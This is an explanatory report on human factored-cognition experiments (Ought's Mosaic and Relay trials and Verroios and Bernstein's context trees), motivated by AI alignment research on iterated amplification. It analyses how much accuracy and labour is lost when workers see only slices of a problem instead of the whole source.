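# Human workers who see only part of a problem compared with one person who reads the whole

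## What the experiments compare and why they were run

Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into small, self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a worker who need not know the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, gave that name to a project it ran with human participants from 2018 to 2020. Crowdsourcing researchers had tried something similar a few years earlier. These studies compared slice workers, who see only a small part of the source or of the work done so far, with whole-source readers, who work alone and may read or watch the entire source. Slice workers tend to do worse or to need far more labour. How much worse they do, and why, matters to people who hope to oversee advanced AI systems piece by piece.

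Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the project with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can answer many questions, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose that during those 15 minutes the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to sped-up copies of themselves. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own time to work, but the person gets its answer immediately. The person can now do much more. If each copy can also delegate to 100 further copies, it is no longer obvious which questions, if any, remain out of reach.

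Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a toy example. A worker opens a workspace, the screen on which a piece of the task arrives, and finds the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. Two other people, who each see only their own multiplication, send back 1,505,700 and 250,950. Someone else adds those two numbers to one more 5019, and the first worker replies 1,761,669. The helpers never learn what their calculations are for. Arithmetic splits cleanly in this way, but it is much less clear that understanding a novel does.

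### The proposal behind the experiments

The idea came out of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers can train a model to win at Go because the rules determine who won. No such rules exist for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, and one person cannot judge a model's work on them very well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) worried that developers would use a convenient short-term proxy instead, and that a model optimized heavily for that proxy would behave badly.

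Their alternative is iterated amplification. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer straight away, and begin again with the improved model as the helper. At first the model's answers are noise and the person is effectively alone. Later, if all goes well, the person is coordinating a team of able assistants. The imaginary end point is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH": a person who can consult copies of the same setup, each containing a person who can consult further copies, without limit. No one can build HCH. It serves as a yardstick, because a question that HCH could not answer is one that amplification probably cannot teach a model to answer. (How much HCH would add to what ordinary human teams can do is itself in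 dispute.)

This approach is attractive because each step is small enough for a person to follow, so a bad answer would have to come from a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to people. That offers some reassurance but doesn't guarantee a good answer. Ought itself raised the concern that every worker might act sensibly on what they could see while the overall computation went wrong in a way none of them could see.

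The experiments in the 2018 paper used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hard-coded program rather than a person split them up. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results therefore gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

Ought took up that question with the hypothesis that people can split any cognitive task, recursively, into self-contained pieces that each take a human about ten minutes. The time limit varies, from 15 minutes in the thought experiment to 90 seconds in some of Ought's trials. The hypothesis is demanding because it covers every cognitive task and requires each piece to be self-contained, meaning that the worker needs nothing beyond what the workspace shows. Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people normally solve only after long learning, such as an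 exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, where the reader relies on weeks of practice that nobody has written down.

According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the experiments used people, even though the aim was to train machines, because machine learning was not yet good enough at open-ended reasoning. Ought did build a system around GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that split up questions needing several web searches and answered about 30% of them correctly. On estimation puzzles, such as how many cells a certain tiny frog has, the model's splits matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought planned to learn from people first and then gradually hand their work over to models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued for such studies more widely, calling on psychologists and other social scientists to work on the human side of alignment, and named Ought's project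 as earlier work of this kind.

Ought began with factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 it moved to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of checking an answer that someone else produced. If the task were to list the nouns in a sentence, participants in factored generation would have to find the nouns, while those in factored evaluation would only have to say which of two proposed lists was better. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

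Comparing a team with one person who reads the whole source sets a higher standard than amplification needs. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies of a model, working together, do better than one copy alone. A 10% improvement from ten copies would be enough, even if it were wasteful. Ought's hypothesis is stronger: that teams of people who each work briefly can match one person with all the time and context they want. A team could fall well short of that person and still supply a useful training signal. A gap therefore doesn't necessarily refute amplification, although one that no amount of further splitting could close would limit what the method can achieve.

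### How this differs from ordinary crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing marketplaces already split big jobs among strangers, but the requester, who pays for the job, usually decides the split in advance. For example, a requester with a thousand photographs might have each worker label ten. The pieces are independent, and the requester already knows how to put them back together. In factored cognition, the workers decide how to split the problem as they go. Each worker chooses whether to answer a question or ask a subquestion, and what to ask, and whoever receives the subquestion has the same choice.

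*Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) describes two earlier crowd systems, CrowdForge and Turkomatic, in which workers helped to divide up the task, recursively in Turkomatic's case. Its own method instead builds up from small pieces. The experimenters cut a story and a film into short segments and paid workers to summarise neighbouring segments, then to summarise the summaries, until one text covered the plot. Workers wrote all the summaries, but the experimenters decided how the segments and summaries were grouped. Other workers then received the summaries as context when they rated the importance of each segment.

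*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) also gave workers pieces that someone else had prepared. Experts who had read a whole film review built an argument about it, and slice workers judged the argument one step at a time. Both studies therefore test how well people handle the pieces they are given. They don't show whether people who haven't seen the whole problem can split it well, which is a broader question and probably a harder one. Ought's 2018 trials with exam questions did leave the splitting to the participants.

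### Three kinds of whole-source baseline

The studies use different baselines to judge workers who see only part of a problem, so the performance gaps they report measure different things.

One option is to compare workers who see only a slice with a measured group that is given everything. Verroios and Bernstein recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had some of them read the whole story or watch the whole film. They scored both groups against a separate answer key from four experienced freelancers. Because the marketplace and the scoring were the same, a difference in accuracy is good evidence about the effect of seeing the whole, but poor evidence about how well a careful reader would have done. Verroios and Bernstein concede that marketplace workers "may slack", and they write that these workers had "supposedly" seen the entire film.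 If workers given the whole source skim it, the difference in accuracy shrinks even though the method is no better.

Another option is to estimate how long one person would take. In an end-of-year progress update, Ought (2018) put the time for certain reading-comprehension questions at 5 to 10 minutes for one person and at least one to two hours with factored cognition. The update reports no timed comparison group. An estimate like this is enough to show that factored cognition takes several times as long, but not how accurately one person would answer.

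The remaining option uses people who have read the whole source to set the correct answers. In Ought's 2020 study, a claim counted as true if an expert who had read the review thought it at least 90% likely to be true, and as false if the expert thought it at least 90% likely to be false. This measures how often workers who see only part of the text agree with someone who knows all of it, but not how an ordinary reader of the whole text would have scored, because the expert's answers are correct by definition. Flaws in those answers also count against the workers. When Ought rechecked 12 claims labelled true that the judges had rejected, it found five whose truth was ambiguous. Of nine claims labelled false that the judges had accepted, three were not necessarily false.

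In July 2018 Ought planned a trial with about five participants to learn how much harder the work is under true isolation than when one person does the entire breakdown. That person has all the context but still has to write out every subquestion. This comparison would be useful because an ordinary reader of the whole source doesn't have to write subquestions, so a gap between that reader and a team combines the effect of losing context with the effect of having to spell everything out.

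### The measures

The accuracy gap is the score from reading the whole source minus the score of the method under test, in the study's own units. The labour ratio is the total time spent by the workers who each see only a slice, divided by the time one person needs for the same task.

Person-time and elapsed time are easy to confuse. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, which took seven hours of elapsed time and about 50 hours of person-time. Its estimate of "one to two hours" for the reading questions could mean either. The labour ratio is between 6 and 24 if the estimate is the workers' total time, and higher if it is elapsed time with several people working at once.

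Waiting makes it even harder to account for a worker's time. Ought considered stopping the clock while a worker waits for the reply to a subquestion, but the worker can go on thinking, which defeats the time limit. Ought preferred to have a fresh person take over after each reply, working from the notes in the workspace. This removes the free thinking time but adds another handover, in which one worker passes notes or answers to the next.

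A gap of ten points may be large or small, depending on how badly people do with no help at all. The share of the gap recovered takes this into account:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{slices alone}}{\text{whole source} - \text{slices alone}}$$

"Slices alone" is the score of people who get a piece of the source and nothing from anyone else. A share of 0 means the method did not improve on that score, and a share of 1 means it matched the score of the whole-source readers. Machine-learning researchers use a fraction of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", for strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits this measure to Burns and colleagues in 2023.

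Weak-to-strong research has exposed two weaknesses in the fraction. It is invalid when the floor is higher than the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out, and unreliable when the two are close together. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4 and the ceiling model 19.6 on a test of 500 mathematics problems, but they scored 9.34 and 20.12 on a test ten times as large. The gap between the two scores, which is the fraction's denominator, was nearly a third larger on the second test.

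The studies also differ in how much people saw in the condition with the least information. In Verroios and Bernstein's study, workers in the slices-alone condition saw four consecutive segments of the story or film. In Ought's 2020 study, participants in the lowest condition saw only a claim, with no text, and guessed correctly whether it was true for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance.

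To see how the measures fit together, suppose a long inquiry report comes with 100 yes-or-no questions. People who each see one page get 55 right, a factored team gets 70, and a paid group that reads the whole report gets 80. The accuracy gap is 10 points, and the share recovered is (70 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 0.6. If one person needs four hours to read the whole report and the team works through 144 ten-minute pieces, the team uses 24 hours of person-time and the labour ratio is 6. With 12 people working at once and nobody waiting, the team finishes in two hours, half the single reader's time.

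Changing only the baseline changes the share recovered. If the paid group had skimmed the report and scored 72, the share would be 15/17, or about 0.88. If the experimenters had used full readers as the answer key, the whole-source score would be 100 by definition and the share would be 15/45, or about 0.33. The team's work is identical in all three cases, so a difference in share between two studies may reflect only the choice of baseline.

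## Exploratory trials with exam questions and programming puzzles

Ought ran its first trials with several participants in the autumn of 2018. Its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) mentions only informal tests up to then, with a single user at a time. By the end of December, Ought had collected about 100 hours of participants' work. Half came from Mosaic, a web app in which people answered exam questions through a tree of subquestions, and half from Relay, in which programmers took turns at a mathematical puzzle. Splitting the work seems to have added a good deal of time in both trials. Ought didn't time anyone working alone in either trial, so any figure for the added time depends on an estimate of how long one person would have needed.

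Mosaic and Relay limited participants in different ways. A Mosaic worker saw one workspace and usually had 90 seconds, so they might fail because someone else held the information they needed. A Relay player could read the puzzle and everything earlier players had left behind, but had only ten minutes to both read and work, and might fail for lack of time to take it all in.

### Reading questions in Mosaic

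Ought held its seven one-hour sessions online over two months, with participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit) and similar organisations. In six sessions, they worked on multiple-choice questions about reading passages from the SAT, an American university admissions test. The time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace, applied in every session except the last.

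Ought wrote an automatic scheduler to assign work, after its original plan to have a human manager hand out the tasks proved harder than expected. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the exam questions, and made sure that subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Each workspace had a time budget, which a worker could use there or pass on in part to a new subquestion.

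An invented example gives some idea of how workers spend their time. Suppose a woman's letter describes her brother's new business, and the exam question asks whether her tone is admiring, doubtful, amused or resentful. The first worker can't read the whole letter closely in 90 seconds, so they ask what the second paragraph reveals about her view of the business. Another worker replies that she calls it "bold", which could be praise or a polite way of saying foolish. A joke in the opening lines shows which she means, but the second worker never saw it. Someone now has to think of asking about the opening, another worker has to read it and write an answer, and a third has to combine the two answers. One person reading the whole letter would have noticed the joke without these extra steps.

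In the second session, participants worked on five exam questions, which produced five separate trees. They also met in a chat to discuss strategy and problems. Ought's total of roughly 50 hours for the whole trial includes such discussions, so participants spent less time than that answering questions, though Ought doesn't say how much less.

Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the one-hour limit and thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. This may well be right, since an unfinished tree is not a wrong answer, but Ought didn't hold longer sessions to test it. Some trees may have been one step from the answer when the hour ended, while others may have been making no progress. The time gap is the only numerical result. Ought published no count of questions solved or attempted, so nobody can calculate an accuracy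 gap for Mosaic.

### Between 6 and 24 times as long

The labour ratio of 6 to 24 rests on Ought's estimate of 5 to 10 minutes for one person and "at least 1-2 hours" for a team. The lower end sets the slowest single reader against the fastest team, and the upper end does the opposite:

$$\frac{60\ \text{min}}{10\ \text{min}} = 6 \qquad\qquad \frac{120\ \text{min}}{5\ \text{min}} = 24$$

Both pairings are a little odd, because they assume that the questions one person finds slow are the ones a team finds quick. If harder questions take everyone longer, a five-minute question takes the team one hour and a ten-minute question takes it two. The ratio is then 12 in both cases, which is probably the better single figure. The words "at least" also mean that the ratio could be higher than 24.

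The sessions offer some clues to whether Ought meant elapsed time or person-time. Ought explained that participants ran out of time because sessions lasted an hour, which suggests elapsed time. But the attendance figures fit person-time just as well. About 50 person-hours over seven one-hour sessions comes to about seven people per session. Seven people working on five questions for an hour can give each question at most 1.4 person-hours on average, and less once they stop to discuss strategy. If a question needs one to two person-hours, such a session would finish some questions and leave others open, which is roughly what happened.

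If Ought meant elapsed time, the range of 6 to 24 becomes roughly 8 to 34 with 1.4 people working on each question at once, or 42 to 168 with all seven on a single question throughout. The second case is unlikely because the scheduler spread people out, but it shows how much the range depends on one undefined word. The range of 6 to 24 is safe to use only as the most favourable reading of Ought's estimate.

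Even on that interpretation, the overhead is too large to come from reorientation alone. At 90 seconds a visit, one to two hours of labour is 40 to 80 visits, while a single reader needs the equivalent of three to seven. Workers spend part of each visit reading the workspace and guessing what the asker wanted, but to explain a ratio of 12 by itself, this would have to take up all but 7.5 of the 90 seconds. The trees probably also contained work that a single reader never does, such as rereading the same lines for a different subquestion or answering a subquestion that turns out not to matter.

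In July, Ought planned to compare isolated workers with one person who does the entire breakdown. That comparison could have helped to separate these drawbacks, but the December update contains no such result.

Ought was hesitant to conclude much. Factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and Ought was confident that the same participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard core of the problem. An exam passage is a strange test case because one person can read the whole passage in a few minutes.

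### Programming in ten-minute turns

Relay began as an idea for a game. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, wondered how much slower programming would become if nobody could work on a problem for more than ten minutes. To find out, Ben Goldhaber built an app for Ought and ran the trial from September to November 2018.

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people normally solve by writing a short program. One of the easier ones asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The answer is more than 190 million, too many to list by hand, so the solver needs a mathematical idea as well as working code. Goldhaber expected that the puzzles in the trial would take one of his players 20 to 90 minutes alone, and that taking turns would be substantially slower.

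A player who joined a chain received the puzzle, a shared document with everyone's notes, and a browser-based code editor. After ten minutes, the next player took over. The app enforced the time limit but did not require players to split the puzzle into parts. A chain ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which the Project Euler site checks automatically. Relay thus had an indisputable answer key, which few of these experiments had. Because only one person worked on a chain at a time, ten minutes on the clock was ten minutes of labour, so Relay avoids the ambiguity in the Mosaic figure.

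Ten minutes can be barely enough to understand a puzzle of this kind, so a chain does best when someone leaves a task that the next participant can finish without understanding the whole puzzle. One participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in a single turn. On other puzzles, the same participant opened ten pages of notes with no obvious next step and sometimes spent the whole turn reading them.

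In December 2018 Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and had made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, spending about 47 hours and solving four. Goldhaber and Owain Evans later wrote a longer account, which GreaterWrong's index of posts, *Ought*, dates to 17 July 2020. They report 103 volunteers and 48 hours, but the same number of puzzles and solutions. In 2018 Ought counted 25 puzzles with at least five attempts, whereas Goldhaber and Evans count 25 with chains of more than five people. They also date the Mosaic experiments to 2019, although the first seven sessions took place in November and December 2018.

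None of these differences matters much. At ten minutes each, 281 attempts come to 46.8 hours, so the total seems to have been calculated from the number of attempts rather than timed. At the same rate, 48 hours is 288 attempts, so five more players and seven more attempts would explain the change.

The 10% success rate (four puzzles out of 40) is a poor measure of what Relay could do. The average puzzle received seven turns, or about 70 minutes, while one person might have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles received four turns or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes, and many people working alone would also have failed in that time.

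### What the ten timed puzzles cost

For ten of the 40 puzzles, including the four that were solved, Goldhaber and Evans report the time players spent on each and an estimate of how long one person would have taken. The totals are below.

| Puzzles | Minutes spent in Relay | Estimated minutes for one person | Labour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved | 240 | 141 | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved | 1,230 | 255 | 4.8 and rising |
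| All ten | 1,470 | 396 | 3.7 and rising |

The 70% figure in the top row understates how much longer the work takes when people take turns. The row includes only puzzles that somebody solved, so it mostly shows chains that went well, while the slow ones stay in the row beneath.

One more success would have raised the solved puzzles' ratio considerably. The six unsolved puzzles had used an average of 205 minutes each, against an estimate of 42.5 for one person. If the next turn had solved a puzzle with those figures, the solved group would have used 455 minutes against 183.5, and its ratio would have risen from 1.7 to about 2.5. Players had already spent nearly five times the estimate on the unsolved puzzles, and that ratio is a minimum because nobody knows how many more turns they needed.

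The ratio of 3.7 for all ten is a minimum for the same reason. Dividing the time by the number of solutions gives a harsher result. Players spent 1,470 minutes and got four answers, or about 368 minutes per answer. One person working exactly to the estimates would have needed 396 minutes for all ten, or about 40 per answer, so Relay took a little over nine times as long per answer. This calculation treats all the work on unsolved puzzles as wasted, even where a chain was making progress. The true ratio could also be higher, since some of the six unsolved puzzles might never have been solved however long the chain grew.

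Some of the unsolved chains clearly made headway. After 13 attempts at a puzzle called "A Scoop of Blancmange", the answer was off by one part in a hundred million, which still counted as a failure. Seven people made significant progress on the heavily mathematical "Empty Chairs" but did not finish it. Players of "Prize Strings", by contrast, built quickly on one another's work and had the right answer within three attempts. Splitting the work into turns therefore did not always hurt much, but scoring chains only as solved or unsolved hides how close the others came.

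All of these ratios also depend on untested estimates of how long one person would take. People do underestimate how long programming takes, and if the four solved puzzles in the top row would really have taken one person about an hour each instead of 35 minutes, Relay required no extra working time on them. Estimation error is less likely to explain the gap for the unsolved puzzles, because the estimates would have to be nearly five times too low. Goldhaber and Evans still warn against a direct comparison, and conclude only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles than working alone.

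The ten puzzles took up 24.5 hours, about half of the trial's total time. The remaining 30 took around 45 minutes each, and players solved none of them. Those failures are very weak evidence about decomposition, because the chains stopped at about the time one person might have been finishing.

### Forty-one players and one wrong line

The longest chain had 41 players and ended without an answer. At ten minutes each, they spent almost seven hours on a single puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans traced the failure at least partly to one faulty line of code that was still there when the last player left.

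The puzzle is Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, adjacent digits differ by exactly one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9 at least once. The solver has to count the pandigital step numbers below $10^{40}$.

There are far too many candidates to check one at a time. Brumme's published solution, *Problem 178* (2017), instead builds the numbers digit by digit and stores only three things about each unfinished number: its latest digit, how many digits are still to come, and which digits have appeared so far. The digits that have appeared are recorded in a bitmask, a row of ten switches. When a 7 appears, for example, the program turns on the switch for 7. If all ten switches are on at the end, the number is pandigital and the program counts it. Unfinished numbers that match in all three respects can be completed in the same number of ways, so the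 program has to calculate this only once for each combination. There are at most $1024 \times 10 \times 40 = 409{,}600$ combinations, and the program runs in under a hundredth of a second.

The Relay players also used a bitmask, but their code set the switch for a number's first digit to "False", as if that digit had not appeared. This makes no difference when the first digit appears again later. In 10123456789, for example, the 1 appears again in third place, so all ten switches end up on. But the only 9 in 9876543210 is its first digit, so the switch for 9 stays off and the program leaves out a number it should count. If the rest of the code was sound, it would have run without an error message and produced a total that was too low.

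A small test would have exposed the fault. The only pandigital step number below $10^{10}$ is 9876543210, so the program should return 1 for that limit. With the faulty line it would return 0. Even a newcomer could run such a test in less than ten minutes, but knowing to suspect the old code is hard. A late player could see only a wrong answer and a large body of notes and code by other people. The error might have been in the mathematics, in the latest change or in a line that dozens of predecessors had left alone.

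Someone working alone could have made the same mistake and lost an afternoon to it, but they would have remembered which lines they wrote in a hurry and which they had checked. Workers who hand over code usually don't pass on their doubts about it. The chain is an excellent illustration of how context gets lost, but it can't show how common the problem is, because it is a single case and Goldhaber and Evans chose it for being instructive. They claim only that the line was probably one of the obstacles.

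### Strangers, beginners and uneven skill

Ought named several reasons why Relay might have gone badly that have little to do with splitting up problems. Skill at Project Euler puzzles varied widely, and some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone even with unlimited time. This can inflate the labour ratio. For example, if half of all turns go to people who are unable to help, the chain takes twice as long as it would with capable players, and a ratio of 3.7 falls to about 1.9 once those turns are left out. Differences in skill could also make the ratio too low, if a chain that was making no progress happened to reach an unusually strong player who simply solved the puzzle. To tell these effects apart, Ought would have had to time the same people both alone and in a chain.

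Most players were also strangers to one another, so they had little basis for trusting the code they inherited, and Ought confirmed that players did introduce bugs. Checking all of the existing code takes a player's whole turn, but errors like the one in the 41-player chain survive if nobody checks.

The players also lacked practice. A group does better when each player makes a small contribution and leaves the work tidy for the next person, instead of pushing for the answer themselves. According to Ought, people need several attempts to learn this. The 98 players made 281 attempts, an average of about three each. A minority did much of the work, so the typical player probably made fewer than three and left before learning to work this way.

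The Relay figures come mostly from beginners, but for Mosaic, Ought wanted a mostly stable group that could build skill from week to week. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, confirmed that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research behind them, and said that it planned longer ones with paid contractors. The early participants had good reason to make decomposition work, but they had not settled basic questions, such as whether a worker should use the whole time budget or hand back time that seemed unlikely to help. The time gap in Mosaic therefore comes from a motivated team that was still working out its rules.

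By the end of 2018, Ought had started running Relay with small, stable teams to deal with these problems. Their results might have shown how much of the drop in performance came from inexperience, but Ought later stopped work on Relay, and the 2020 account doesn't report the teams' results separately.

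## A controlled comparison: rating the scenes of a story and a film

The size of the gap in Ought's 2018 trials is an estimate. In 2014, Verroios and Bernstein measured such a gap directly by comparing how two groups rated the importance of segments of a story and a film. One group read or watched the whole work, and the other saw only slices of it.

A scene's importance depends on the rest of the plot, so workers who saw only part of the source still had to make a judgment about the whole when they rated a scene. For example, a gunfight may be decisive in a political film but hardly matter in a war film that contains a dozen of them.

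### Cold hands and hot hands

The story was *Hard Feelings* by Barbara D'Amato. Two police officers, Suze Figueroa and her partner Bennis, go into a burning apartment and find a man lying on the living-room floor. Both touch him briefly before hurrying on to rescue a baby. Figueroa says he was cold and already dead, but Bennis says he was still warm. Their superiors suspect that the officers left a living man to burn and that Figueroa lied to hide it.

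Both officers are telling the truth. Minutes earlier, Bennis had slapped snow onto another man whose hair and jacket were on fire. Bennis's hands were cold, so the dead man's skin felt warm to him. Figueroa had been feeling her way along a hot wall, so the same skin felt cold to her. She demonstrates this at the inquiry with two cups of water. Her commander dips the fingers of one hand in hot water and the fingers of the other in cold, then touches her arm with both hands. Her arm feels warm to the hand from the cold water and cold to the other.

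A worker who sees only the segment with the snow reads about a dramatic rescue. They may well rate it highly, but for the wrong reason, since nothing in it suggests that the temperature of Bennis's hands will matter. The hot wall takes up only half a sentence. The explanation comes near the end, so the worker who reads it may have no say in how the earlier segments are rated. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the same difficulty in training a language model to summarise books piece by piece, and gives mystery books as an example of a source whose early details prove important only later.

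Missing context does less harm to ratings of other kinds of material. *Bringing Structure into Summaries* (2017) describes preliminary tests in which workers rated single statements from documents on educational topics, with minimal context, and the ratings were reasonably good. The importance of a factual statement is probably easier to judge in isolation than that of a story detail such as a handful of snow.

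### Four conditions and an answer key

Verroios and Bernstein cut the 4,193-word story into 29 segments of about 145 words, without splitting any paragraph. They cut the 104-minute film, *The Master Plan*, into 30 segments of about three and a half minutes. The film follows a teenage girl caught between her scientist grandfather and her fundamentalist father, and a fair amount of it serves artistic purposes more than the plot.

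They compared four conditions:

- **Local:** each worker saw four consecutive segments and nothing else. That is about a seventh of the story, or 14 minutes of the film.
- **Global:** each worker read the whole story or watched the whole film, then rated every segment.
- **Context tree:** workers rated segments with the help of summaries that other workers had built up from the parts.
- **Root summary only:** each worker did the local task but also received the tree's summary of the whole plot.

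The last of these is an ablation, a version of the method with one component removed to show what that component contributes. In every condition, a segment's score was the average of four workers' ratings. All the workers lived in the United States and had approval rates of at least 97% on more than 500 earlier tasks.

The answer key was the average of rankings by four freelancers with experience reviewing films and novels. Each went through all the material and ranked the 15 most important segments, with all other segments tied for last place.

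The freelancers largely agreed with one another. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical orderings and 0 for two unrelated ones, averaged 0.743 over the six pairs of raters for the story and 0.855 for the film. Agreement was higher for the film because all four freelancers put the purely artistic segments at the bottom. A high correlation can therefore reflect agreement about what to leave out as much as about what matters most. Verroios and Bernstein found that the top five segments were all critical to the plot and about equally important, and that the freelancers disagreed significantly over their order.

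### Building the summaries

Work on a context tree starts with the segments. For the story, a worker read four consecutive segments, wrote a short summary of the events and picked the segment that best represented the group. Four workers did this for each group, so each group had competing summaries.

One layer up, a worker received three neighbouring groups. They read all four summaries of each group, 12 in total, voted for each group's best summary, and then wrote a new one covering all three groups. They could also look at the representative segments, so they didn't have to rely entirely on other people's summaries. Four workers again did each task. The process continued until one summary, the root, covered the whole plot.

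If one worker calls a character "Suze" and another uses "Figueroa", a reader two layers up may think they are different people. Verroios and Bernstein had the requester supply a standard name for every major character in advance. This help is modest, but it comes from someone who already knows who the main characters are, which no slice worker could know at the start.

### Passing the summaries back down

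A second set of workers then rated the segments. Each worker read the summary of the whole plot, then the summaries of smaller and smaller parts of it, down to their own group of segments. For each segment in the group, they described the most important event and rated it from 1 to 7.

The raw ratings from different groups are not comparable. People tend to overrate events they have just spent time on, so many segments end up with similar, mildly positive scores. They also use the scale differently. One worker may give 7 to important segments and 5 to unimportant ones, while another gives 5 and 1. Verroios and Bernstein therefore rescaled each rating with the weight that the group itself had received one layer up:

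$$\text{weight of a member} = \frac{\text{worker's rating of that member}}{\text{worker's highest rating in the group}} \times \text{weight of the group}$$

In their example, the group has a weight of 0.5 and a worker rates its three members 3, 3 and 6. The highest rating is 6, so the weights are

$$\frac{3}{6}\times 0.5 = 0.25, \qquad \frac{3}{6}\times 0.5 = 0.25, \qquad \frac{6}{6}\times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

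Each member's final weight is the average over the four workers who rated it. A scene in a minor subplot can't outrank the subplot, no matter how exciting its readers found it.

The rule corrects only part of the difference in how workers use the scale. Under the same weight of 0.5, the worker who gives 7 and 5 produces weights of 0.5 and 0.36, while the worker who gives 5 and 1 produces 0.5 and 0.1, so their highest weights match but their lowest are still far apart.

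It also makes mistakes near the root hard to repair. Suppose the summary of one stretch of the story leaves out the hot wall, and workers give that stretch a weight of 0.3. A later worker may read the original segment, notice the wall and rate the segment 7, but its weight cannot exceed 0.3. The method restores context to the workers at the bottom, but only the context that the summaries kept.

### How close the tree came

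The main measure was precision at $k$, which is the share of a method's $k$ top-rated segments that are also in the answer key's top $k$. If four of a method's top six are in the key's top six, precision at 6 is about 0.67. Picking segments at random would score about 0.2 at $k = 6$ and 0.5 at $k = 15$, so scores at different values of $k$ are not directly comparable.

In one run on the story, three of the tree's top five segments were also in the freelancers' top five, a precision of 0.6. These were the snow, the moment when both officers touch the man, and the two cups of water. The solution of the mystery depends on exactly these segments, so the summaries had evidently given the raters the right information.

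For the film, the tree's precision was three to four times that of the local condition when $k$ was below 9, and one and a half to two times as high when $k$ was from 9 to 15. The ratios are this large partly because the local workers did badly. Precision cannot exceed 1, so if the tree scored at least three times as high at $k = 8$, the local workers scored at most 0.33. Random picking would have scored 0.27, so seeing fourteen minutes of the film helped workers very little in identifying the most important scenes.

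The gain was smaller for the story, where the tree's precision was on average 50% higher than the local condition's when $k$ was below 12. Local workers were less far behind because a plot point is easier to recognise in a short passage of text than in a few minutes of film.

For the film, the tree scored very close to the whole-source viewers when $k$ was above 4. For the story, it scored within 0.05 of the whole-source readers when $k$ was above 7, which closed most of the gap between them and the local workers. For instance, if local workers scored 0.40 at $k = 10$ and the tree did 50% better, the tree would score 0.60 and the whole-source readers less than 0.65. The tree would then have closed more than 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the gap.

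Some of this closeness may come from tree workers reading more attentively than whole-source readers. Verroios and Bernstein required tree workers to describe an event before rating it, to make sure the workers had read the summaries. They mention no such check on the whole-source readers, some of whom may have skimmed.

Adding more raters did not make up for missing context. Verroios and Bernstein averaged two, four, six and eight ratings per segment, this time measuring rank correlation with the key. For the film, the local condition did not improve at all as ratings were added. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, but it can't add information that none of the raters had. The context tree improved faster with more ratings than the local or global condition, and with enough of them it was practically equivalent to the global condition.

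### When one summary is enough

Verroios and Bernstein tested whether the root summary, which covers the whole plot, could account for all of the full tree's benefit. For the story, workers who received the root summary along with their four segments did about as well as those who used the full tree, and the difference was not statistically significant. This summary briefly mentioned almost every important piece of the plot, so a worker who came across the snow could already see why it mattered.

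For the film, the root summary alone raised precision above that of the local condition, but not to that of the full tree. Verroios and Bernstein attribute this to the important plot details that a paragraph about a 104-minute film inevitably leaves out. Summaries of shorter stretches have room for more of these details.

That is plausible, but the ablation removed several things at once. Workers in that condition had no summaries of the intermediate stretches, did not have to describe an event before rating it, and had their ratings averaged without rescaling. Any of these could account for some of the film's shortfall. The result shows that the downward phase as a whole helped with the film, but not which part was responsible.

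### Differences smaller than one scene

The significance tests used precision at 6, because picking six of 30 segments cuts the film to a fifth of its length. The tree differed significantly from whole-source viewing for the story but not for the film, even though the story's gap became small at higher values of $k$. Every other pair of conditions differed significantly, except the full tree and the root summary for the story.

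The way Verroios and Bernstein produced these results matters a great deal. They collected ten ratings for each segment or group and then formed every possible set of four:

$$\binom{10}{4} = 210.$$

Each set gave one possible outcome of the experiment. To compare two conditions, the researchers drew 100 outcomes from the 210 and calculated the difference in average precision, repeating this 1,000 times. They considered a difference significant if the middle 99.2% of these values did not include zero. They raised the level from the usual 95% because they were making six comparisons.

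However, the 210 outcomes all recombine the same ten ratings, and two sets of four share 1.6 ratings on average, so they are not separate experiments. Drawing 100 outcomes at a time shows how precisely their average is known, but gives little evidence of how a new group of workers would have done.

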